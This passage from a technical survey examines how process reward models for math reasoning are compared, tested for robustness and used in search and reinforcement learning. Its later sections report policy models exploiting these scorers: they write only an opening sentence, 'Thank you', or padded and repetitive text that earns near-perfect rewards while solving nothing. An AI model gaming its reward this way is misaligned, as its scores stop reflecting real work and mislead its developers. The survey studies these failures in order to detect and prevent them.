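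Step labels cost more than outcome labels even when both cover the same solutions, because people have to read the steps, while a program can check final answers almost for free. Lightman and colleagues found that a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar results, which they think explains why Uesato and colleagues had seen little difference between the two kinds of label. A comparison at a single dataset size could therefore mislead a developer with a fixed budget.

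The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) learns from both step labels and final-answer labels, so comparing it only with an ordinary PRM would give it an information advantage. The paper therefore includes extra baselines that also use both kinds of label, including an existing method with an added outcome objective.

### Four types of reward model in fourteen domains

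*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic comparison of step scoring and outcome scoring. It compares four types of reward model, all starting from the same base models. Each type judges either steps or whole solutions, and either outputs a score directly (a classifier) or writes out a check first (a generative model).

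In the mathematics experiments, each model was trained on PRM800K and then chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier, as Lightman and colleagues also found. Both generative models beat both classifiers, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

They then trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 domains, including law, medicine, history and physics. The training set had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to 2,063 test questions, and the time needed to score one solution.

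| Method | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 54.15% | 57.16% | – |
| ORM classifier | 61.54% | 65.38% | 0.0005 |
| PRM classifier | 61.51% | 65.55% | 0.0005 |
| Generative ORM | 63.88% | 70.02% | 0.0571 |
| Generative PRM | 59.06% | 64.26% | 0.0306 |
| pass@N | 71.56% | 86.05% | – |

The two classifiers are effectively tied. Changing the learning rate or the number of trainable parameters moved the PRM classifier's score between 64.0% and 66.0%, a range more than ten times the gap between the classifiers. The generative ORM's lead is much larger and held overall with solutions from four other policy models.

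Although the design is unusually careful, some differences remain:

- In mathematics, the ORM learned only from PRM800K solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had avoided because so many of them are wrong. The MMLU-Pro solutions had no such selection. The PRM's lead in mathematics, and its disappearance elsewhere, may therefore partly reflect the training data rather than the subject.
- The generative models learned from checks written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, while the classifiers saw only labels. The generative ORM also averaged ten checks per solution and took over 100 times as long as a classifier.
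- On MMLU-Pro, the generative ORM had 171,780 written checks to learn from and the generative PRM had 94,156.

### Why step scoring lost its lead

Lee and colleagues mainly blame the length of solutions. Their PRM classifier takes the lowest step score as the solution's score, which penalises longer solutions. They support this explanation with a theorem about the product of step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the PRM's error in the log score is the sum of its errors on the T steps. They assume that these errors have an average variance of at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that no covariance between nearby steps is below −ρ. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

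$$E[\text{error}^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

With σ² = 0.04 and no correlation, the typical error in the log score is at least 0.45 for a five-step solution and 0.89 for a twenty-step one. The PRM's probability would then typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 for the short solution and 2.4 for the long one.

The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives a bound on their error that doesn't depend on solution length. But it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed value at every length, so the contrast between ORMs and PRMs comes largely from that assumption. ORMs could also be less accurate on longer solutions.

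The measurements give more direct support. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the final answer was right. Lee and colleagues also give weaker evidence from a comparison across domains, correlating each model's improvement over majority voting with the average solution length in a domain. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the PRM classifier, 0.32 for the ORM classifier and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 domains, only the generative PRM's correlation is clearly different from zero. The 95% interval for the PRM classifier, for example, runs from about −0.57 to 0.49.

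Lee and colleagues also base their argument on solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which they call "aha" solutions. PRMs did particularly badly on these, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. These are the same 521 ProcessBench solutions that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs notice flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues count accepting such a solution as a failure, while Lee and colleagues count rejecting one as a failure, so a PRM that detects every error would score perfectly on the first test and zero on the second. The result therefore counts against PRMs only if the final answer is all that matters.

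Label noise may also have hurt the step scorers. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, the PRM classifier got much worse, while the generative PRM was more robust. They suggest that the generative PRM's weak results on MMLU-Pro came instead from how its training data was filtered. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels, which happened less often for long solutions. As a result, the training solutions differed in length from the test solutions by about three steps on average, compared with half a step for the generative ORM.

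That explanation is plausible, but attempts to fix the problem didn't confirm it. Replacing about 60% of the step labels with ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash, or loosening the filter, kept more of the written checks, but neither change brought the lengths much closer to the test set's or improved accuracy.

For choosing answers outside mathematics, a generative ORM looks like the best of the four types if the developer can afford it. These tests can't show which type is best at locating errors, because they all score only final answers.

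### Problems in both the training and test data

PRM800K includes 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in MATH's test set. Lightman and colleagues added them because they were collecting many solutions per problem and worried that the PRM would overfit the 7,500 training problems. They held out the other 500, chosen at random, for testing. Anyone who trains a PRM on PRM800K and tests it on the full MATH test set is therefore testing it mostly on problems whose labelled solutions were in its training data.

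Researchers can avoid this overlap by testing only on the 500 held-out problems or by removing the shared problems from the training data. ProcessBench requires the second approach because it also takes problems from the MATH test set. Zheng and colleagues removed every PRM800K sample whose problem appears in ProcessBench, and Pisano and Navigli removed all the MATH test problems. Lee and colleagues mention no such filter in their description of the mathematics data. Since their four types of reward model all trained on PRM800K, any overlap probably affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between types.

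A PRM trained on PRM800K may have learned from the original version of an edited PRMBench test solution, so its training data may overlap with the text of the benchmark itself.

These groups removed shared problems as a precaution, without measuring how much those problems would have inflated the scores. Measuring the inflation would require training two PRMs on the same number of samples, one with the shared problems and one with other problems of similar difficulty in their place.

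Lightman and colleagues had their large reward models choose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams. The exams were released after they had compiled the base model's pretraining data. The PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. This is some reassurance that the large PRM's lead did not depend on familiar problems, but the two reward models still had different training data.

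Filtering a PRM's training data also doesn't remove problems from its base model's earlier training data. Lightman and colleagues searched their mathematical pretraining text for MATH problems but couldn't rule out reworded copies. They expected any leaked problems to help all their methods about equally. That is reasonable for reward models that share a base model, but much less so for those built on different ones.

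### One model family in many roles

In the research on the Qwen PRMs, models from the Qwen family write solutions, complete them, judge them and score them. This could favour the Qwen PRMs in several ways:

| Role of Qwen models | Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model for the PRM | A better starting point for this test | Measured: 14 points higher than Llama, but the Qwen model also specialises in mathematics |
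| Writers of the PRM's training solutions and 69% of ProcessBench solutions | The PRM knows the style and common mistakes | Not measured separately |
| Judge of the training labels and divider of ProcessBench solutions into steps | The test's steps suit PRMs trained on this judge's labels | Not measured |
| Policy models in the Qwen team's Best-of-N tests | The ranking of PRMs may not hold for other policy models | Not measured in those tests |

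Training on Qwen's solutions can't be the deciding factor in ProcessBench scores. The Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K, which contains solutions from OpenAI's models, did better than its PRMs trained on Qwen solutions with Monte Carlo or judge labels. Training on Qwen's solutions could still add a few points to a PRM's score, which is enough to change the order of two similar PRMs.

ProcessBench records which model wrote each solution, so it would be easy to check whether training on Qwen solutions gives a PRM an advantage in judging them. Llama models wrote 1,066 of the solutions and Qwen models wrote 2,334. A tester could compare two PRMs, only one of which was trained on Qwen solutions, and see whether that PRM's lead is smaller on the Llama solutions. Comparing a single PRM's scores on the two groups would be less reliable, because the groups may differ in difficulty.

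### When a few problems decide the result

Even with matched training and no overlap, two PRMs can differ by chance. The results from Zhang and colleagues contain three good examples.

AIME24 has only 30 competition problems but counts for a sixth of the average over six problem sets, so one problem moves that average by 0.56 points. When choosing among 64 solutions per problem, the released 7B Qwen PRM picked a correct one for six problems (20.0%), and the Qwen 7B PRM trained on PRM800K did so for seven (23.3%). The released 7B PRM's average was 0.2 points below majority voting, so one more correct AIME24 answer would have put it ahead.

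The 72B ORM's slight average lead over the 72B PRM also depends on AIME24, where the ORM solved eleven problems and the PRM solved seven. Over the other five sets, the PRM led by 1.1 points. A lead of four problems isn't strong evidence, even if the ORM solved every AIME24 problem that the PRM did. The two would then differ on only four problems, and if each were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

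In the second example, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels by 1.0 point in average Best-of-8 score, and about 0.7 points of that lead came from Minerva Math. That set has 272 problems, so the scores of 41.9% and 37.1% mean 114 and 101 right answers, a difference of 13. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, the Monte Carlo PRM led by 0.7 points, or about 35 problems, but this added only 0.1 points to the average lead because the average weights each set equally.

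The third is the 72B PRM's 58.1% average for locating errors in flawed solutions with right answers:

| Problem set | Errors located | Share | Weight of one solution in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 of 7 | 28.6% | 3.57 points |
| MATH | 72 of 94 | 76.6% | 0.27 points |
| OlympiadBench | 101 of 161 | 62.7% | 0.16 points |
| Omni-MATH | 167 of 259 | 64.5% | 0.10 points |

Pooling the four sets, so that every solution counts equally, gives 342 of 521, or 66%. The standard error is about 2.1 points for the pooled figure and 4.6 points for the average of the four sets. The seven GSM8K solutions account for almost 90% of the variance in that average. Pooling also puts EurusPRM-Stage2 ahead of Skywork-7B, reversing their ranking.

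Half of these 521 solutions come from Omni-MATH, so the pooled figure depends heavily on one set of very hard problems. An average over sets is a reasonable alternative when the developer cares equally about the type of problem each set represents and no set is tiny.

### A paired comparison

Only the problems that one PRM got right and the other got wrong help determine whether the 13-problem lead on Minerva Math could be chance. The two PRMs chose from the same eight solutions to each problem, so they mostly got the same problems right and wrong. Computing a separate error margin for each PRM and combining the two ignores this correlation. That method gives a difference of 4.8 points with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 13.0.

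If b problems are right only for the first PRM, c only for the second, and there are n problems in all, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

Zhang and colleagues don't give b and c, but their other figures set limits. The difference b − c is 13. At least one of the eight solutions had the right answer for 134 problems, so the two PRMs must have agreed on a right answer at least 114 + 101 − 134 = 81 times. The two extremes are:

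| | Both right | Only Monte Carlo PRM right | Only human-label PRM right | Neither right | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least disagreement | 101 | 13 | 0 | 158 | 2.2 to 7.3 points |
| Most disagreement | 81 | 33 | 20 | 138 | −0.4 to 10.0 points |

The same published percentages could come from a clear lead or from one that might be chance. To tell which, a reader needs the result for each problem, or at least b and c, the numbers of problems that only one of the two models got right. Minerva Math also had the largest gap of the seven sets, and the largest of several gaps tends to exaggerate the true difference.

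A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula:

1. Make a table with one row per problem, recording whether each PRM's chosen solution was right.
2. Draw as many rows as there are problems, at random and with replacement, so that some problems appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the PRMs on the rows drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

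The bootstrap is especially useful for scores that have no simple error formula. For ProcessBench, a tester can resample flawed and error-free solutions separately within each problem set, then recalculate the F1 scores and their average each time. If a test has several solutions to the same problem, the tester should resample whole problems with all their solutions, because a PRM that misjudges one solution to a problem may misjudge the others too.

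An overall difference can hide a loss on one type of problem. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of training on logic problems, reports that one mix of training problems beat an alternative by 5.5 points over 11,700 test items (interval 4.5 to 6.4). On the 2,359 items that tested inductive reasoning, the same mix was 2.5 points behind (interval 0.2 to 4.8).

The formula also shows how large a test has to be. If two PRMs disagree on a share d of problems and are close in accuracy, an interval of plus or minus w requires about

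$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2 d$$

problems. With disagreement on 10% of problems, an interval of plus or minus one point takes about 3,800 problems. With the 500 held-out MATH problems, the interval is plus or minus 2.8 points, so the one-point leads common in this field are well within it.

Resampling the problems doesn't capture the variation between training runs. If a developer trains each PRM once, a narrow interval shows only that one particular model beat another on this kind of problem. To conclude that one training method is better, the developer needs several runs of each. Lee and colleagues, for example, averaged five runs for most of their results.

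### What to report

A paper that compares reward models should give:

- the base model, training solutions, label source and number of labels for each reward model, with a note of which ones differ
- how much tuning each method received, and how much computation it needs to score a solution
- which test problems also appear in the training data, and how the researchers removed them
- which model families wrote, divided and judged the solutions, with separate results for each family of solution writers where possible
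- the number of problems behind every percentage, and whether the average weights problem sets or problems equally
- a paired interval for each important difference, with the number of problems that only one of the two models got right
- the spread over several training runs
- the step scores and the result for each problem, so that others can repeat the comparison

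## Testing scores under rewritten solutions, search and reinforcement learning

A PRM that makes few mistakes on ordinary solutions can still be a poor guide for search or training. Ordinary solutions contain only the errors that a policy model happens to make. A search or training algorithm selects for high scores, so it also finds wrong steps that the PRM accepts. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a step introduced the impossible condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5. The PRM scored it 0.973, and the search ended in a wrong answer.

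Agrawal and colleagues explain the danger with a standard result from reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of the usual penalty on the policy model for moving away from its starting point, the best possible policy chooses a step y with probability

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training and r is the PRM's score. Suppose half of the policy model's next steps are correct and score 0.80, 49% are wrong and score 0.20, and 1% are wrong but score 0.99. Training changes the mix as follows:

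| Penalty β | Correct | Wrong, low score | Wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | 64% | 34% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 53% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 99.6% |

Moderate training against the PRM removes the wrong steps it detects, but stronger training replaces correct steps with the rare wrong ones it misses. This PRM would still get an excellent benchmark score, because it accepts only 2% of wrong steps in ordinary solutions.

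### Rewriting solutions without changing their answers

A developer can look for such weaknesses without training anything, by rewriting solutions in ways that shouldn't affect the score. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems and plant an error in half of the solutions. They then made three kinds of change:

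- **Padding** adds steps that only restate earlier ones ("Let me restate what we have so far").
- **Reordering** moves steps that don't depend on each other. A solution can work out a = 2 · 3 before or after b = 5 − 1, as long as both come before a + b.
- **Confident wording** adds phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition" to each step.

After they removed unusable cases, 4,687 solutions remained.

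The tests measured two effects: score inflation and the drop in correlation between scores and correctness. A score counts as inflated if it rises by more than 10% of its original value. If every score rises by the same amount, there is inflation but no loss of correlation. If scores move up and down at random, the correlation falls although the average stays the same. The inflation measure also misses increases in high scores, because a score above 0.91 can't rise by 10% if the maximum is 1.

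Shihab and colleagues used the mean of the step scores as the score for each solution. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and padding adds m steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$. If the original steps keep their scores, the mean changes by

$$\frac{k\bar r+m\bar r_{\text{new}}}{k+m}-\bar r=\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r)$$

Padding therefore raises the mean only if the new steps score above the old average. It helps weak solutions most, because a restatement is easy to get right. Adding three restatements that each score 0.95 raises a five-step solution's mean from 0.60 to 0.73, but doesn't raise a mean that is already 0.95. With twelve restatements, the weak solution reaches 0.85, which beats an unpadded correct solution that averages 0.80. If the solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, extra steps can't raise it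 unless they change the scores of the original steps.

The table shows the results for five PRMs and for a general Llama model prompted to judge solutions.

| Model | Correlation before | Drop, padding | Drop, reordering | Inflated, padding | Inflated, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
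| Skywork 8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow 8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

Confident wording had little effect on correlation (a drop of at most 0.020), though it inflated 13.9% of the Qwen PRM's scores.

The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. Padding inflated almost half of the Qwen PRM's scores, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.345 with correctness, compared with 0.253 for Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly under padding, so a developer who watched only for rising scores would have missed the damage. RLHFlow looks stable mainly because its scores were only weakly related to correctness before padding.

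Padding reduced the Qwen PRM's correlation more than usual on GSM8K, where short solutions make m/(k + m) larger. But length alone doesn't explain these drops, because neutral filler text lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012.

The labels limit what these figures can show. Shihab and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a PRM's correlation falls when it correctly marks down a flawed solution with a right answer. Many of the wrong solutions contain a planted error, which may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one. People checked only 500 of the rewritten solutions and judged that reordering had broken 11.3% of those they read, for example by using a quantity before defining it. If the unchecked solutions are similar, some of the score changes after reordering are justified.

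### Changes of style and changes of logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PRM's scores stay stable under harmless edits and change under harmful ones. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, applies eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions or their questions. GPT-4o made the edits and checked the harmless ones for equivalence, and people reviewed cases where the score changed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in a solution's score, which is the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step score for Skywork.

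| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely affected either PRM's scores, but the effects of broken logic were uneven. Skywork's scores hardly fell when a solution gained an unfounded assumption. The Qwen PRM's scores fell by 0.78 on average, but many fell by a full point while others barely moved. The result for mismatched questions is unclear, because the paper's text describes Skywork as the better detector while its table of averages shows Qwen doing better.

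The finding that longer wording doesn't raise the Qwen PRM's scores doesn't necessarily contradict EST-PRM. Tiwari and colleagues lengthened existing steps and took the minimum step score, while Shihab and colleagues added new steps and took the mean. Developers should therefore run such tests with the aggregation rule that their finished system will use.

Tiwari and colleagues also ran gradient-based tests and found that the smallest PRM they studied was much easier to mislead than the two larger ones.

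### Search guided by step scores

Search depends more on accurate PRM scores than Best-of-N does, because a wrong score partway through can remove every path to the right answer. The Qwen team tested greedy search, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy model proposed eight candidates for each next step and the PRM picked one. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, this solved an average of 66.6% of problems across seven test sets, while Best-of-8 with an ORM of the same size solved 66.5%. The two methods generated similar amounts of text, so guiding every step brought almost no benefit over scoring finished solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter PRM, greedy search solved 63.5%, one percentage point more than majority voting.

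*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy model and the released Qwen PRM of the same size on 23 test sets. Beam search kept the best four partial solutions at each step. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly completed promising partial solutions and passed the final scores back up the tree.

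| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8, last step score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from Best-of-8. One multiple-choice test set, MMLU STEM, greatly lowers the tree search average. Tree search scored 31.7% on it, and Best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Averaged over the other 22 sets, tree search scored 73.0% and Best-of-8 72.6%, a gain of only 0.4 points for eleven times as many tokens.

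Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to unreliable scores on unfinished solutions. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The weaker early correlation doesn't necessarily mean the PRM scored those steps wrongly, since a solution that is correct so far can still go wrong later. But a search still has to use these early scores to choose between unfinished solutions.

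PRM-guided search can also lose its advantage over plain sampling as the number of solutions grows. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with plain sampling by pass@N, where N is the number of finished solutions. With one solution each, PRM-guided search was over 20 points ahead on GSM8K. With 32, it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and almost 30 points behind on MATH. They also examined failed searches guided by a value model and found that 77% to 89% had discarded every workable path at some step. The PRMs in this study were trained on Math-Shepherd labels, so better PRMs might discard fewer workable paths. Agrawal and colleagues found that beam search on mathematics and coding problems improved when they reduced the Qwen PRM's false acceptances.

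### Counting compute

Whether search is worthwhile depends on how well other methods do with the same compute. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but their beam search generated eight candidates at every step for each path it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text. Their comparison therefore exaggerates beam search's early lead and understates its later deficit.

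A fairer count includes every token that the policy model writes, even in discarded steps, and every token that the PRM reads. The cost of each token is roughly proportional to the size of the model that processes it. Take a 7-billion-parameter policy model, a 72-billion-parameter reward model and solutions of ten 100-token steps:

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens scored | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
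| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 8,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-8 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 11 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates, earlier steps cached | 8,000 | 8,000 | 11 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates, re-reading earlier steps | 8,000 | 44,000 | 58 |

With the compute used for Best-of-8, a developer could take a majority vote among about 90 solutions. If the PRM reprocesses the partial solution for every candidate, search uses five times as much compute as Best-of-8, even though the policy model generates the same amount of text.

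If only generated tokens are counted, the tree search by Cinquin and colleagues would be fairly compared with Best-of-87, and their beam search with about Best-of-20. Greedy search with six candidates generated fewer tokens than Best-of-8, so Best-of-5 would be a closer match. Papers should also report the time taken, since search must wait for scores after every step, while sampling can generate all its solutions at once.

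### When the policy model learns to please the PRM

Reinforcement learning puts the most pressure on a PRM because the policy model itself changes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. They used a different PRM in each of two runs:

| PRM | Reward | Accuracy | What the policy model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
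| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong solutions |
| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence |

The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines the two runs. In the Qwen run, the policy model ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks for mistakes has nothing to penalise.

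A test on the Skywork run measured how much of the higher reward came from style. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, while keeping the mathematics the same, lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% isn't necessarily due to better mathematics, because accuracy stayed near zero during training.

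These runs show that a policy model can earn high PRM rewards without solving anything, but they are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice. The policy model was small and the problems were very hard for it, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. An accuracy of 3–4% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 is about one right answer. A run with final-answer rewards on the same problems would have shown whether this policy model could improve at all.

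Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw similar failures with larger policy models and easier problems. Their PRM, trained on PRM800K, had an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same human labels. Policy models trained with it still learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for the first step can't depend on whether a solution follows.

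### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest reward from that step onward and give no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. The invented example below has two planning steps followed by three wrong ones. The PRM's scores here can be negative.

| Step | PRM score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
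|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "We need to find the numerator." | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2. "Let's set up an equation." | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3. Wrong step | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4. Wrong step | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 5. Wrong step | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Under the sum, step 1 gets positive credit although the solution fails. If the policy model stops after step 2, the credit for step 1 rises to 5, and every further planning step adds more. Under the minimum, extra planning can't raise the credit, but stopping early still can, because the lowest score becomes 2 instead of −2.

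Their experiments fit this pattern. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum was stable for over 200 steps, but the policy model began to exploit the PRM at step 270, as eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

Taking the minimum doesn't prevent every shortcut. When Cheng and colleagues used the average reward per step as the baseline, the policy model learned to put its whole solution into one step. They removed this bias by computing the baseline over tokens instead.

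### Combining step scores with final answers

PRM rewards improved the policy models before the exploitation began. Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on about 8,000 problems, with rewards based on PRM scores alone, final answers alone, or PRM scores for all problems plus final answers for a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets, recalculated from the individual results.

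| Base model | Untrained | PRM only | Answers only | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

PRM rewards worked about as well as checking every answer, and runs that used them needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Combining the two worked best for all three models and made training more stable. The combined method's largest lead, five points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less impressive than it looks because nine-tenths of it came from AMC23, where the method solved nine more of the 40 problems. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the PRM-only figures don't show the later decline.

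A final-answer check can also reward bad solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM rewards in a combined run, the policy model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check rewarded them, and training collapsed within five updates. Penalising repetition didn't help much, because the policy model began to produce repetition that the detector missed.

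*VeriGate* uses PRM scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, and otherwise bases rewards on the answer check alone. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every answer in the group is wrong, the answer check gives them all the same reward, so there is nothing to learn from. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced such groups on 45.6% of MATH problems. With *VeriGate*, average accuracy on six test sets rose by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

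The method compares each step's total future reward with the group average, so a trick that raises every score by the same amount brings no advantage. A trick that appears in only some of the solutions still brings an advantage, and new tricks usually start that way. The method also relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where *VeriGate*'s own measurements show that PRM scores match correctness least well. The accuracy gains suggest that noisy guidance on such problems can still be better than none.

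Math-Shepherd and the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues both beat outcome reward models, which is further evidence that PRM rewards help training. The evidence from Agrawal and colleagues is weaker. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model, replacing the Qwen PRM with their own raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it slightly on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They don't give the model's accuracy before training, so it's unclear whether training with either PRM improved it.

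### Tests before and during training

A developer can easily test for many of these failures in advance by scoring an empty answer, an opening sentence with no mathematics, a wrong solution padded with restatements, and a correct solution to a different question. If any of them scores as high as a genuine solution, a policy model may learn to produce it. Tiwari and colleagues also recommend a short reinforcement learning run as a stress test before deployment.

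Filters that try to catch manipulated solutions afterwards are less promising. Shihab and colleagues tried three on Math-Shepherd. The best one took the lower of the PRM's score and a general language model's score. It flagged 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, along with about 5% of unmanipulated ones. It also compared each rewritten solution's score with the original's, but a developer would have no original if the policy model padded its solutions from the start.

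During training, the most useful control is a measure of success that the policy model isn't trained on. Cheng and colleagues spotted the exploitation at step 270 because they recorded final-answer accuracy even in runs that didn't use it as a reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter policy model against seven deliberately weakened checkers, in a setting outside mathematics where a program can check the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome. An exact checker also scores every output, which shows the gap between reward and truth at each step of training. Ordinary written mathematics has no exact checker for steps, so developers can easily track only final answers.
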